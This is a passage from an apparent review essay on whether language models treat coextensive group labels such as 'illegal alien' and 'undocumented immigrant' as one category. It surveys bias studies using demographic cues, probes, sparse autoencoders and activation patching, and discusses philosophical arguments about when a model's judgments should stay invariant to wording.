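The earlier formula for partly overlapping labels relies on the shared-category hypothesis, since it gave each subgroup the same rating under every label. The separate-associations hypothesis is that the model has learned how people use "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant", but nothing inside it connects the two phrases to the same people. The writer hypothesis is that the label mainly changes what the model infers about the writer's politics, identity or wishes.

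| Test | Shared category | Separate associations | Inference about the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two labels for one group | answers change in similar ways | answers change in similar ways only if the phrases occur in similar texts | answers change in similar ways if the same sort of people use both |
| Alter the model's representation of the group under one label | judgments under the other label change too | judgments under the other label stay the same | little effect on the label gap |
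| State who wrote the text | the label effect remains | the label effect remains | the label effect shrinks |

All three hypotheses could be partly true of the same model. The separate-associations hypothesis is hard to refute from answers alone, because phrases for the same people tend to occur in similar texts and so would often produce similar answers even if the model had no single category for the group.

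### Four ways to signal the same race

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues to one group have the same effect. They took 501 requests for advice compiled by Kearney and colleagues and varied the symptoms, jobs and cities to produce 14,440 questions. Users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law, and the right answer never depended on race or gender.

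The researchers then added cues about the user's identity, which brought the total to 14.8 million prompts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Cue | Form in the prompt |
|---|---|
| First name | a stored note that the user's name is, for example, Tyrone |
| Dialect | the question itself in African American English |
| Conversation history | an earlier chat between a Black or white American and a chatbot |
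| Stated identity | a stored note such as "User is a Black male" |

For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue, then correlated these shifts across questions. Three lists of typically Black names produced almost identical shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99, although the lists had few names in common. The shifts from names and from stated identities correlated at 0.84. Shifts from conversation histories correlated with those from other cues at about 0.7, and shifts from dialect correlated with those from other cues at only 0.49.

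On average, shifts for the same race under different types of cue correlated at about 0.66. When the type of cue stayed the same but the race changed from Black to white, the correlation was about 0.98.

This looks like strong evidence against a shared category, because the type of cue mattered far more than the group. But a note at the top of a prompt may change the answer whatever the note contains. Let d(k, r, p) be the shift in the answer to question p when a cue of type k signals race r. The shift has two parts:

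d(k, r, p) = s(k, p) + g(k, r, p)

Here s is the effect of having any cue of that type, and g is the additional effect of the race it signals. If s varies between questions much more than g does, the shifts for Black and white users will correlate almost perfectly under each cue. This would happen even if the model treated the two groups differently and that difference were the same under every cue. Each type of cue has its own s, so correlations between types would be lower. The figures of 0.98 and 0.66 therefore mainly show that the form of a cue matters.

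Tonneau and colleagues compared Black and white users under the same type of cue, which removes s. They divided the average answer for Black users by the average for white users, so a ratio above 1 means more "yes" answers or higher salaries for Black users. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue.

For both race and gender, the direction of the gap reversed between at least two cues in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, a researcher who used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion about the existence or direction of a gap from the one supported by the majority of cues.

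Most of these gaps were small, and the test for a reversal was fairly lenient. It counted a reversal when two ratios fell on opposite sides of 1 and their confidence intervals did not overlap, even if neither ratio differed significantly from 1. The ratios ran from 0.950 to 1.000 in Llama's legal advice and from 0.999 to 1.018 in GPT-5.2's salary advice, so in both cases one cue revealed a gap and another revealed almost none.

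The other reversals are a problem for a simple shared category, which should push answers in the same direction under every cue. The hypothesis can still be true if each cue's connotations outweigh the category's effect. The cues also suggest different people, since only some Black Americans speak the dialect and first names hint at social class. A model with a single category might therefore average over different subgroups. But a category with so little influence compared with the cues would not help much in predicting the model's behaviour.

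### Inferring a user's race

Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. When a note stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 guessed correctly more than 99% of the time, and OLMo 2 did so 65.1% of the time. Llama and GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" much less often from other cues. Llama did so for 14.5% of prompts with dialect cues and GPT-5.2 for 9.7%. The two models made this guess in between 4.7% and 35.6% of cases from names, and in less than 2% from conversation histories.

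OLMo 2 never guessed that a user who wrote in the dialect was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. Its ratios were 1.04 and 1.08 in the two yes-or-no tasks and 0.92 for salaries, meaning it recommended salaries about 8% lower for questions in the dialect. This fits the idea of separate associations, because the dialect changed the answers without any detectable inference about race.

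OLMo 2's answer of "white" when it had to guess doesn't completely rule out a hidden inference about race. *Before the Word* (2026) reviews evidence that models can hold facts that they don't express in their answers, so OLMo 2 might still have encoded some information about race. The dialect comparison also had no white equivalent, only the original question in standard English, so the ratios include any reaction to informal writing.

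To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a regression for each model and task:

answer = question + β₁ × inferred race + β₂ × cued race + β₃ × reading level

The "question" term restricts the comparison to different versions of the same question. Inferred race is the race the model predicted, and cued race is the race the researchers meant to signal. Reading level is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of schooling a text requires. The type of cue accounted for 45% of the variation in reading level. Conversation histories raised the reading level by about five grades, while dialect lowered it by 0.65.

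Reading level predicted the answer in all nine combinations of task and model, and inferred race did so in seven. Where inferred race mattered, it had a larger effect than cued race. The table shows the estimated effects on recommended salaries.

| Model | Model infers a Black user rather than a white one | Cue signals a Black user rather than a white one | Text is one grade harder |
|---|---|---|---|
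| Llama 3.1 | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo 2 | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2 | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

Various cues seem to affect a model's answer partly through the same inference about the user's race. This is some evidence that the model has a shared category for the group.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, particularly for OLMo 2. OLMo 2 guessed "Black" for prompts with Black cues only when a note stated the user's race. The regression doesn't adjust for the type of cue, so the $339 could be an effect of the note rather than of inferring race.

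The estimates also depend on which other text features the regression includes. In Llama's legal advice, inferring that the user was Black raised the share of "yes" answers by 9.4 percentage points before the researchers adjusted for reading level and by 4.2 points afterwards. When they also adjusted for features such as length and politeness, the effect fell to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. Most of the other significant effects remained.

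In a regression on the dialect prompts alone, Llama recommended $11,057 less when it inferred that the user was Black, while GPT-5.2 recommended $6,214 more. The regression didn't control for which question was asked, so these differences may arise because the models inferred race more often for some jobs than for others.

### Personas and stated identities

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven models, using about 10.5 million responses. The cues were a name or stated identity in the user's message, the same two cues in the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), and chat histories written by people or by language models. The tasks included giving practical advice, checking medical claims and deciding who was at fault in Reddit disputes.

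Weeber and colleagues found that answers under any two cues had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.96. This doesn't contradict Tonneau and colleagues' lower figures, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers, not the shifts that the cues caused. A software engineer will usually get a higher salary recommendation than a cleaner under any cue, and such differences between questions raise the correlation.

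The choice of cue nevertheless affected which groups seemed to receive different treatment. For each cue, the researchers made 24 comparisons, looking for significant differences by gender, race or age in each of eight tasks. They found 20 when the user's message stated the identity, nine with chat histories written by people, and one with names in the system prompt. Another cue led to exactly the same differences in only two of the nine cases found with chat histories.

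Weeber and colleagues conclude that models do not connect a user's name or chat history with their internal representation of an explicit identity. The models' answers alone can't establish this, because a model might make the connection only weakly. Tonneau and colleagues found that models often fail to infer race from a name, and a racial category can't have much effect if the name rarely activates it.

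The strong effect of stated identities also fits the writer hypothesis. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a user's statement about herself as a request to tailor the answer. For example, someone who mentions her race before asking about a symptom seems to think her race is relevant.

In both studies, the advice was about the user who wrote the message, so the studies can't separate a model's category for the group from its inference about the writer. The case of Maria could separate them, because a landlord or a charity worker might describe her with either label. Who writes the message probably matters, since some of the models in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study adjusted their answers to the user's stated politics.

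Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, varied the role the models played rather than the user's identity. Five models wrote descriptions of themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. Some prompts gave only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", while others used a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman". The prompts also either assigned the role directly, told the model to think of such a person, or stated the identity in an invented interview.

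Models used fewer stereotyped words when a prompt indicated identity through a surname or in an interview than when it named the group in a direct instruction. The difference was clearest in the language of the descriptions. When an English prompt told Gemma 3 27B to think of a Hispanic person, 69.5% of the descriptions were not in English. All the descriptions were in English when the prompt used a surname or stated the identity explicitly in an interview.

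A fixed association between "Hispanic" and Spanish can't by itself explain why the interview made the effect disappear. The format seems to determine whether the association affects the model's output, perhaps because an interview in English gives the model more English text to continue.

Surnames may reduce stereotypes simply because they are weaker cues. Some models took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, in one case describing a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. When OLMo 2 7B answered opinion surveys in these roles, its answers were closest to those of the real groups when an interview stated the identity explicitly. The average distance was then 0.12, compared with 0.14 for surnames in every format. Stating the identity explicitly led to more stereotypes in some descriptions, but it may also convey more useful information about the group.

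### Why similar answers do not prove a shared representation

The presence or absence of a label effect does not reveal how a model represents a group. If a model rates Maria at 66 under both labels, both phrases may have activated the same category, but two separate sets of associations could also have produced the same rating. Conversely, a model with one category might rate her differently under each label because it combines the category with the label's connotation at a later stage.

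Researchers use several methods to study how a model represents a group internally. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the race mentioned in a text, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. When a linear probe succeeds, the property corresponds to a direction in the activations, although the model may not use that information in its answer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations down into many possible features, only some of which are active at a time, and each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Activation patching copies activations from one prompt to another to test whether they change the answer.

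### Features that respond to more than one label

The closest thing to a comparison of two labels inside a model is *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025). Ahsan and Wallace applied sparse autoencoders to two Gemma 2 models that processed hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. They trained a probe to find the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white.

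In both models, the most predictive feature concerned African American identity. The smaller model's feature responded strongly to both "Black" and "African-American". It also responded to gestational hypertension, which is more common among Black patients, and to incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use.

To test whether the feature influenced answers, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it while asking the models, for each of 500 summaries of hospital stays, whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

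Two labels that refer to nearly the same people activated one feature, as the shared-category hypothesis predicts. The same feature also responded to prison and drugs, so the stereotypes did not come only from the individual labels. If the model stores part of a group's connotation with the category itself, a more respectful label won't necessarily avoid that connotation.

The feature's mixed content also makes the experiment harder to interpret. Strengthening it might have suggested a history of violence or drug use as well as a change of race, and any of these could raise the predicted risk. The experiment changed the feature directly rather than comparing notes that said "Black" with notes that said "African-American".

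Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined individual neurons in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used probes to find directions for racial groups, then looked for neurons that pushed the representation along those directions. One Mistral neuron made "Black", "Negro" and "African" more likely in the output. A Llama neuron did the same for "African", "Afro", "negro" and "blacks".

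A single neuron promotes several of these words even though they have very different connotations. But the lists show only which words a neuron makes more likely, not which labels activate it. Hu and colleagues also kept only neurons whose words clearly matched a racial group, which may make the representation look tidier than it is. Some of the neurons may partly represent a colour, since another neuron in Mistral promoted "dark" along with "Black" and the Chinese character for "black".

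The researchers then compared explicit labels with indirect cues in medical notes, such as the need for a Spanish interpreter. Probes trained on explicit labels mostly led to neurons for racial terms, while those trained on indirect cues led to more neurons for countries and regions. Some neurons, such as the Llama neuron for "African" and "Afro", appeared in both sets.

When asked to guess a patient's race from the indirect cues, Llama wrongly labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. In cases of each model's most common error, Hu and colleagues reversed the influence of neurons linked to the wrong group. Neurons found through explicit labels had the greater effect. Reversing their influence eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models and usually produced the correct one.

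This might mean that the model maps indirect cues and explicit labels to one category before it answers. But the model had to reply with a racial label, and suppressing neurons that promote the word "Asian" would make that reply less likely regardless of how the model reached it. A stronger test would ask the model for something else, such as a treatment recommendation, but the researchers did not run one.

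### When a word does not activate the category

The results for gender give less support for a shared category. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared two gender cues, a writing style associated with women or men and the name at the end of a message. Probes identified the style with an accuracy of 0.988 and the gender of the name with an accuracy of 0.717. Only the style changed the model's output.

If both cues activated one strong representation of the user's gender, the name should have had at least some effect, so separate associations seem more likely here. But the cues were not equally prominent, because style affects a whole message and a name appears only once.

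Even a familiar label may not activate a model's representation of the group it normally names. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested whether models paired negative words with "black" or "white". A model without post-training chose "black" in 64.1% of cases, and the model with post-training did in 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the prompts included racial names, that last model's figure fell to 38.5%.

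The study suggests that post-training made the model more likely to treat the ambiguous words as colours, so that it did not apply the caution it had learned about race. Part of the association may then be ordinary colour symbolism, in which black often stands for something bad. The contrast with the racial names suggests that a model can have a category for a group and still fail to use it when the context doesn't make it clear that the word refers to people.

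### Comparing two labels inside a model

No published study appears to have compared both a model's internal representations and its judgments when two labels for the same social group are swapped in otherwise identical text. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) comes close, but it studies named entities, such as people or places. It measured how well five models grouped different mentions of the same entity and separated mentions of different ones. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall, so models can learn that different expressions refer to the same thing. Social groups may be harder because their labels often overlap only partly.

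Earlier bias research compared first names with group terms. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) created versions of several tests that replaced one with the other. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) found large differences between the two in word vectors from early language models. In one comparison, the larger of two GPT-2 models scored 1.22 with names and −0.06 with group terms, where a positive score means that European Americans are associated with pleasant words. This is consistent with the model having separate associations for names and group terms, but the two differ in much more than connotation. The first paper also warned that cosine similarity, which these scores depend on, might be unsuitable for newer models.

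Maronikolakis and colleagues measured how much a model's internal representations of slurs and group names changed when they trained it to detect hate speech. In the Kenyan data, slurs changed most and group names almost as much, while in the Indian data slurs changed less than random words. These are averages over whole lists of words, so they don't show whether the representations of a slur and its neutral counterpart became more alike.

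Public data from Tonneau and colleagues could supply part of the missing comparison. Their notes about the user's identity included "Black", "Black American" and "African American", but they combined the three in their analysis. Analyzing them separately would measure how the label affects advice.

Researchers could test for a shared category by training a probe to distinguish texts that say "undocumented immigrant" from similar texts about other groups, then applying it to texts that say "illegal alien". If the probe recognised the new label, the model's representations of the two phrases would share at least some information. The training texts would need to include other negative and legal terms, so that the probe did not just learn to recognise official vocabulary.

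Activation patching could show whether the model uses this shared information. If both labels activate the same category equally, copying only the category part of the representation from an "illegal alien" prompt to an "undocumented immigrant" prompt should leave Maria's rating almost unchanged. Copying the rest should transfer most of the label effect. If neither part had the expected effect, the probe would have found information that the model doesn't use in this judgment.

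### Features shared across languages

Labels in different languages offer another test, because they can look completely different but refer to the same people. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* describes earlier work by Clément Dumas and colleagues, who used activation patching to find language-independent representations of concepts. Another study found that factual knowledge stayed largely independent of language through much of a model and became language-specific only in later layers. These results concern ordinary concepts and facts, so they don't show that models represent social groups in the same way.

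The study's own experiments on stereotypes used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with eight or nine billion parameters. In one question, a grandson and grandfather try to book a taxi by phone, and the text states that the grandson is struggling. Probes best distinguished the correct answer from the stereotyped one in the middle layers, but the models' internal numbers had the most influence on the answer in the final layer. The two locations were separated by 36% to 53% of the model's depth, so the layer where a probe detects a stereotype most easily may not be the best layer for changing it.

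The researchers then switched off features from sparse autoencoders one at a time and measured the change in bias in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6% to 18% of the features had a similar effect in all three languages. None had a similar effect across social categories, such as age and disability.

The low figure for languages is weak evidence against shared categories, because the test made them hard to detect. A feature passed only if its effect varied between languages by less than half its average size. Many effects were close to zero, so random variation alone could make a feature fail. A feature might also respond to mentions of old people in every language but affect the answers differently from one language to another, because later layers can use the same information in different ways.

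Of 139 features with existing descriptions, 123 matched the social category for which the researchers had selected them. But switching off a feature sometimes reduced the measured bias and sometimes increased it, so finding a feature for a group is not enough to predict how that feature affects the model's judgments.

### "Us" and "them" inside four models

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, traced the tendency to write more positively after "we" than after "they" in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 660 prompts that named 165 identities, and based their bias score on the probability that a positive or negative word came next.

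For each connection between the models' components, the researchers estimated how much the bias score would change if the connection carried the signal from an altered prompt. Some altered prompts replaced the identity with a meaningless string such as "abc", and others swapped "we" and "they".

The most influential connections were mainly in the middle and later layers. Replacing the signals on the top 1% reduced the bias score by 3% to 36%, depending on the model, while doing the same on an equal number of randomly chosen connections reduced it by 2% to 10%.

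Prama and colleagues conclude that a small set of connections accounts for most of the bias, but another of their tests gives less support for this. When they kept only the 30 highest-ranked connections, the score on their preferred measure differed from the full model's score by 61% to 86% of the full model's score. The bias is local in that some connections matter much more than others, but the top 30 are far from enough to reproduce it.

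The models used only some of the same connections for positive text about "us" and negative text about "them". The 300 most important connections for each overlapped by 76% in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama 2 and 33% in Llama 3. Random sets of the same size would overlap by less than 1%.

This supports a mixture of the hypotheses. The overlap suggests that the two kinds of sentence share some processing, while the differences suggest that the model also responds to whether the writer belongs to the group. But one set concerns positive text and the other negative text, so some of the difference may come from the contrast between praise and criticism rather than from the writer's group membership. The experiment also doesn't compare two names for the same group.

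Changing the connections most important to bias also damaged the models' general language ability, including their grammar judgments and their predictions of ordinary text. Random changes did damage too, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm was specific to those connections.

The locations could also change with further training. After training on the works of Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its most important connections for "us", but Llama 2 kept only 2%. Training meant to reduce the bias left Llama 3 with none of its original top connections for "us". These figures may exaggerate how much the models' processing changed, because a ranking can shift a lot when many connections have similar scores. Still, a map of how one version of a model represents a group may be wrong for the next version, even if the training in between had nothing to do with social groups.

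## When a judgment should change with the label

A label effect alone doesn't show that the model made a mistake. Deciding whether Maria should get the same rating under "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" requires a view about how to judge people, just as it would if a human clerk were rating her.

### The argument for invariance

The case for giving the same judgment under both labels is short:

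1. What we owe a person, such as a fair rating or the right treatment, depends only on facts about that person.
2. Replacing a label with a coextensive one changes none of those facts.
3. The judgment should therefore stay the same.

A swap test changes one phrase in the prompt without changing what Maria's neighbours call her. Being called an "illegal alien" by hostile neighbours may make her life harder, but the test doesn't change whether that happens. The argument doesn't cover labels that only partly overlap, because they may refer to different people.

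A more serious difficulty is that a landlord or a model, like everyone else, has only evidence of the facts, and the choice of a word might be part of that evidence. The conclusion follows only if the label reveals nothing further about Maria that matters to the decision.

Decision theory has a similar principle, which Tversky and Kahneman (1986) call invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They consider it so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it.

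People still violate it. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, respondents chose between two treatments for lung cancer. More patients were alive five years after surgery than after radiation therapy, but 10 in 100 died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation. Radiation was preferred by 18% of respondents when the results were given as numbers of survivors, and by 44% when the same results were given as numbers of deaths. The wording influenced experienced physicians no less than patients.

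The principle applies whenever the person choosing would, on reflection, agree that two descriptions are of the same problem. A landlord who saw both versions of Maria's profile side by side would probably agree that they describe one woman. Respondents in the cancer experiment were choosing for themselves, but a landlord's inconsistency would harm Maria, so fairness is a further reason for invariance. Two applicants with identical records shouldn't receive different ratings because different clerks filled in their forms.

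### What a choice of words can reveal

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, object that two descriptions can be logically equivalent without being "information equivalent". Two descriptions are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses.

In *Framing Effects*, a short survey, Sher and McKenzie give the example of a research team with some successful projects and some failed ones. People are more likely to mention the team's "success rate" if it impresses them and its "failure rate" if it doesn't, even when the record is the same. A manager who gives more money to a team described by its "success rate" may therefore be responding sensibly to the speaker's opinion. Whether two descriptions are information equivalent depends on how people use them, not on logic alone.

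The objection is sound, but it matters whom the information is about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of tenants pay on time, and that a housing officer uses a harsher label for 40% of the tenants who pay and 60% of those who don't. If a file contains the harsher label, the odds that the tenant pays fall from 3 to 1 to:

3 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 2 to 1

The probability of payment drops from 75% to 67%, and a model with no other information should lower its rating by that much. But if the officer uses the same label for every immigrant without papers, the two percentages are equal and the odds stay at 3 to 1. The choice between "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" mostly reflects the writer's politics, which are unrelated to whether Maria pays her rent.

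If the officer formed his opinion by reading Maria's payment record, his choice of word adds no information for a model that has the same record. Lowering her rating because of the word would count the same evidence twice. A label can add information about the person when the writer has seen something that isn't in the file, but then it would be better to ask what the writer saw.

Information about the writer can also affect the rating indirectly, as in the earlier case of the landlord whose contempt for Germans makes his complaints less convincing. To rule this out, a test should take the evidence about Maria from another source, such as bank records.

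An experiment shows how easily readers draw conclusions about people from a writer's wording. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a report that girls and boys perform equally well in mathematics. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which suggests that boys set the standard, and the other said that boys do as well as girls. Participants then chose whether girls or boys were naturally more skilled.

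When asked what had influenced them, most participants cited at least one of these comparisons. Among the 29% who did not, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, but only 35% did after reading that boys do as well as girls. Among those who cited one, the figures were 51% and 29%. Participants who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to choose the group that served as the standard in the sentence.

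Holmes and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from a normal part of understanding language, not from irrationality. That explains why people make the inference but doesn't make it correct. A reader may rightly infer that the writer thinks of boys as the standard, but the report's evidence was the test scores of about seven million students, which don't change with the order of the words. The question also offered no "equally skilled" option, so some participants may have relied on the wording to make a choice they would rather not have made.

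### Valuing the same thing under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can reasonably value one outcome differently under two descriptions, even when they know that the outcome is the same. In one of his examples, the Greek king Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail. He prefers "following the goddess's will" to failing his fleet, but prefers failing his fleet to "murdering his daughter". Each description draws attention to a real reason, and a person who considered only one would misunderstand the situation.

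Sher and McKenzie make a more general version of the argument in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*. The principle of invariance assumes that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. Real preferences are often incomplete. Someone may value a mug at between $5 and $10 without having an exact price in mind. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man torn between caring for his mother and fighting the Nazis may have no higher principle that ranks the two duties. If neither option is better, a person whose choice changes with the description hasn't chosen a worse option either time.

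This argument is somewhat persuasive for questions of policy. "Illegal immigrant" draws attention to a broken law, and "undocumented worker" to a person's job. A thoughtful citizen might care about both and have no exact way to weigh them against each other.

Bermúdez's argument applies much less to Maria's rating. The rating is a prediction of whether she will pay her rent, which will turn out right or wrong, and making it doesn't require weighing one duty against another. Agamemnon also has both descriptions in mind, whereas a model in a swap test sees only one of them in each prompt. The argument supports considering a question under several descriptions rather than following whichever one is in the prompt. Sher and McKenzie limit their claim about gaps to single choices and note that repeated choices raise further problems. A model that rates thousands of tenants makes repeated choices,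 and giving two identical applicants different ratings is hard to justify, even if both ratings are equally defensible.

### Which outputs should stay fixed

The earlier definition of label-invariance covers every possible context, which is more than these arguments support. They support making the same judgment under two labels for exactly the same people when the question is about those people rather than the label, and when the evidence about them doesn't depend on trusting whoever chose the label.

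With a rating, it's easy to check whether the judgment is the same. With free text it's harder, because two answers can give the same advice in different words. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, offer a definition for prompts that differ only in race or gender, for cases where these don't matter to the task. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, Y the model's response, and H(Y) its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The requirement is that, for every possible set of these features h:

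P(H(Y) = h given x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h given x′)

Names, pronouns and other wording may differ between two labels, but the same definition works for both. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) similarly separates content, which should not depend on the user's identity, from style, which may adapt to it.

Tone is the most debatable item on the list. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) asked people how systems that suggest replies to messages should respond to changes in names, family roles, countries, dialect and style. Some wanted the replies to adapt, citing social norms, cultural differences or the wish to match the other person's manner. Others thought adapting was unnecessary, or worried that the system would make false assumptions. A warmer or more casual reply is harmless if the advice stays the same, but talking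 down to a user implies a judgment that they are less capable.

The table applies the distinction to six difficult cases.

| Case | Should stay fixed | May vary |
|---|---|---|
| Triage with a stigmatising note | urgency and treatment | a comment on the wording, or a request to check a claim |
| Moderation of an insult | the view of the people insulted | the decision about the post |
| A quoted historical document | the quotation, and who it refers to | comments on the author and the period |
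| A legal term with its own definition | the result for a person with given facts | the answer, if the terms cover different people |
| A stated preference for a name | the quality and content of the help | the name in the reply |
| A question about a word | the facts about the people | the answer about the word |

In triage, writing "sickler" instead of "patient with sickle cell disease" adds no information about how ill the patient is. If the wording also changes a claim, as many of Huang and colleagues' edits did, the model can recommend checking that claim. "Poor effort" is a reason to repeat a movement test, but not to assume that the patient is well. If a disparaging note suggests that earlier staff didn't take the patient seriously, the model may also recommend a new examination.

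Insult moderation is the clearest case in which an output should change with the label, because the wording is part of what the moderator judges. A platform can reasonably remove a post that calls a neighbour a "Boche" and keep one that calls him German, as long as the model's judgment of the neighbour himself stays the same.

Changing the group named in an insult can also justify a different judgment. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Those two sentences should get the same score, but "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" don't need to, because people often use "gay" as an insult online and don't use "straight" that way. Garg and colleagues call pairs like the second asymmetric counterfactuals,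 and warn that forcing equal scores on them could harm the more vulnerable group.

Garg and colleagues avoid most asymmetric pairs by focusing on comments that human raters have judged non-toxic. A harmless comment usually remains harmless when it mentions another group, but a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it attacks. This approach works less well when the swap replaces one label for a group with another, because the new label may itself be offensive. "My neighbour is German" is harmless, but replacing "German" with a slur makes it an insult. A swap test that requires equal moderation scores therefore has to exclude slurs.

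A model that changes the label when it transcribes a historical document falsifies the source. For example, if a police order from the 1930s uses "Gypsy", replacing the word with "Roma" could also misstate who the order applied to, since the police may have used "Gypsy" for Irish Travellers or anyone else who lived on the road. Outside the quotation, the model can use a current name and explain the difference. It can treat the order's wording as good evidence of what the author thought, but not as evidence that the families named were criminals.

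Legal terms can look like ordinary labels but have their own definitions. The English law of 1960 defined "gipsies" by their way of life, so questions about how it applied to "gipsies" and to "Roma" could have different correct answers. But if a user describes a particular family and asks whether the law covered them, the answer should depend on how the family lived, whatever the user calls them.

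When a user writes that she is Deaf and dislikes the term "hearing-impaired", the model should call her Deaf. It shouldn't infer that everyone with hearing loss shares her preference. Her choice may suggest that she uses sign language, which would matter if she asked about booking a doctor's appointment, but the model can ask her whether she does.

The simplest case is a question about the label itself. "Is 'Eskimo' offensive?" and "Is 'Inuit' offensive?" are about different words, so the answers should differ. Neither answer should change what the model says about life in Igloolik.

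### When the group itself should make a difference

The argument for label-invariance is about two labels for the same people, and it doesn't imply that a model should treat all groups alike. A model could become label-invariant by ignoring every word that refers to a group, but it would then miss important differences between groups.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating all groups the same. They built eight tests in which the right answer sometimes depends on the group. In one question, a clothing store bans employees from wearing headwear, and the model is asked which headpiece the store could refuse to allow at an interview. The correct answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because American law requires employers to reasonably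 accommodate religious practice.

Each test has 1,000 questions where the groups should get different answers and 1,000 where they should not. Let A be the number of questions of the first type that the model answers correctly, and F the number of questions of the second type where it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are:

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + F)

If a hypothetical model gets 600 of the first type right and singles out a group in 200 of the second, it scores 0.60 on the first and 0.75 on the second. A model that always singled out the right group in the first type could still have a poor CtxtAware score if it also always singled out a group in the second.

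Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B did best on existing fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Prompting three of the larger models to avoid bias lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, one model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but changed its answer to "neither" when told to be fair. Prompting models to recognise differences raised their DiffAware scores but lowered their CtxtAware scores.

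Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether the situation justified treating the groups differently before answering the question. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But correcting that first decision didn't always improve a model's final answer, and sometimes made it worse, so recognising a difference is only part of the problem.

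Zhang and colleagues used only the four tests that depend on values, and some of the answers those tests count as correct are disputable. One test counts support for efforts to increase the number of Black Americans in occupations where they are underrepresented as correct. The answer "no effort is needed" may result from missing the imbalance, or it may reflect a political view that many Americans hold. Wang and colleagues accept that users may prefer other values and advise against averaging the tests. The legal questions are stronger evidence because their correct answers don't depend on political views.

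A test for both properties could ask the question about the store once with an applicant who wears a cap for fashion and twice with a Muslim applicant, using a different label for the Muslim applicant each time. The answer should change with the applicant but stay the same when only the label changes.

### Which label the model should use

A model also has to choose a label for its own reply, and repeating the user's word isn't always neutral. If a user asks how many "illegal aliens" live in Arizona, the model can give the same number whether it repeats the phrase or writes "people without legal status", but either choice may look political to someone.

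Asking a model for "correct" language doesn't avoid the problem. In *Do language models practice what they preach?*, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied gender-neutral words in nine models, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1. They compared "congressperson" with "congressman" and "congresswoman", and singular "they" with "he" and "she". For each sentence, they measured the neutral word's share of the probability the model gave to all the alternatives.

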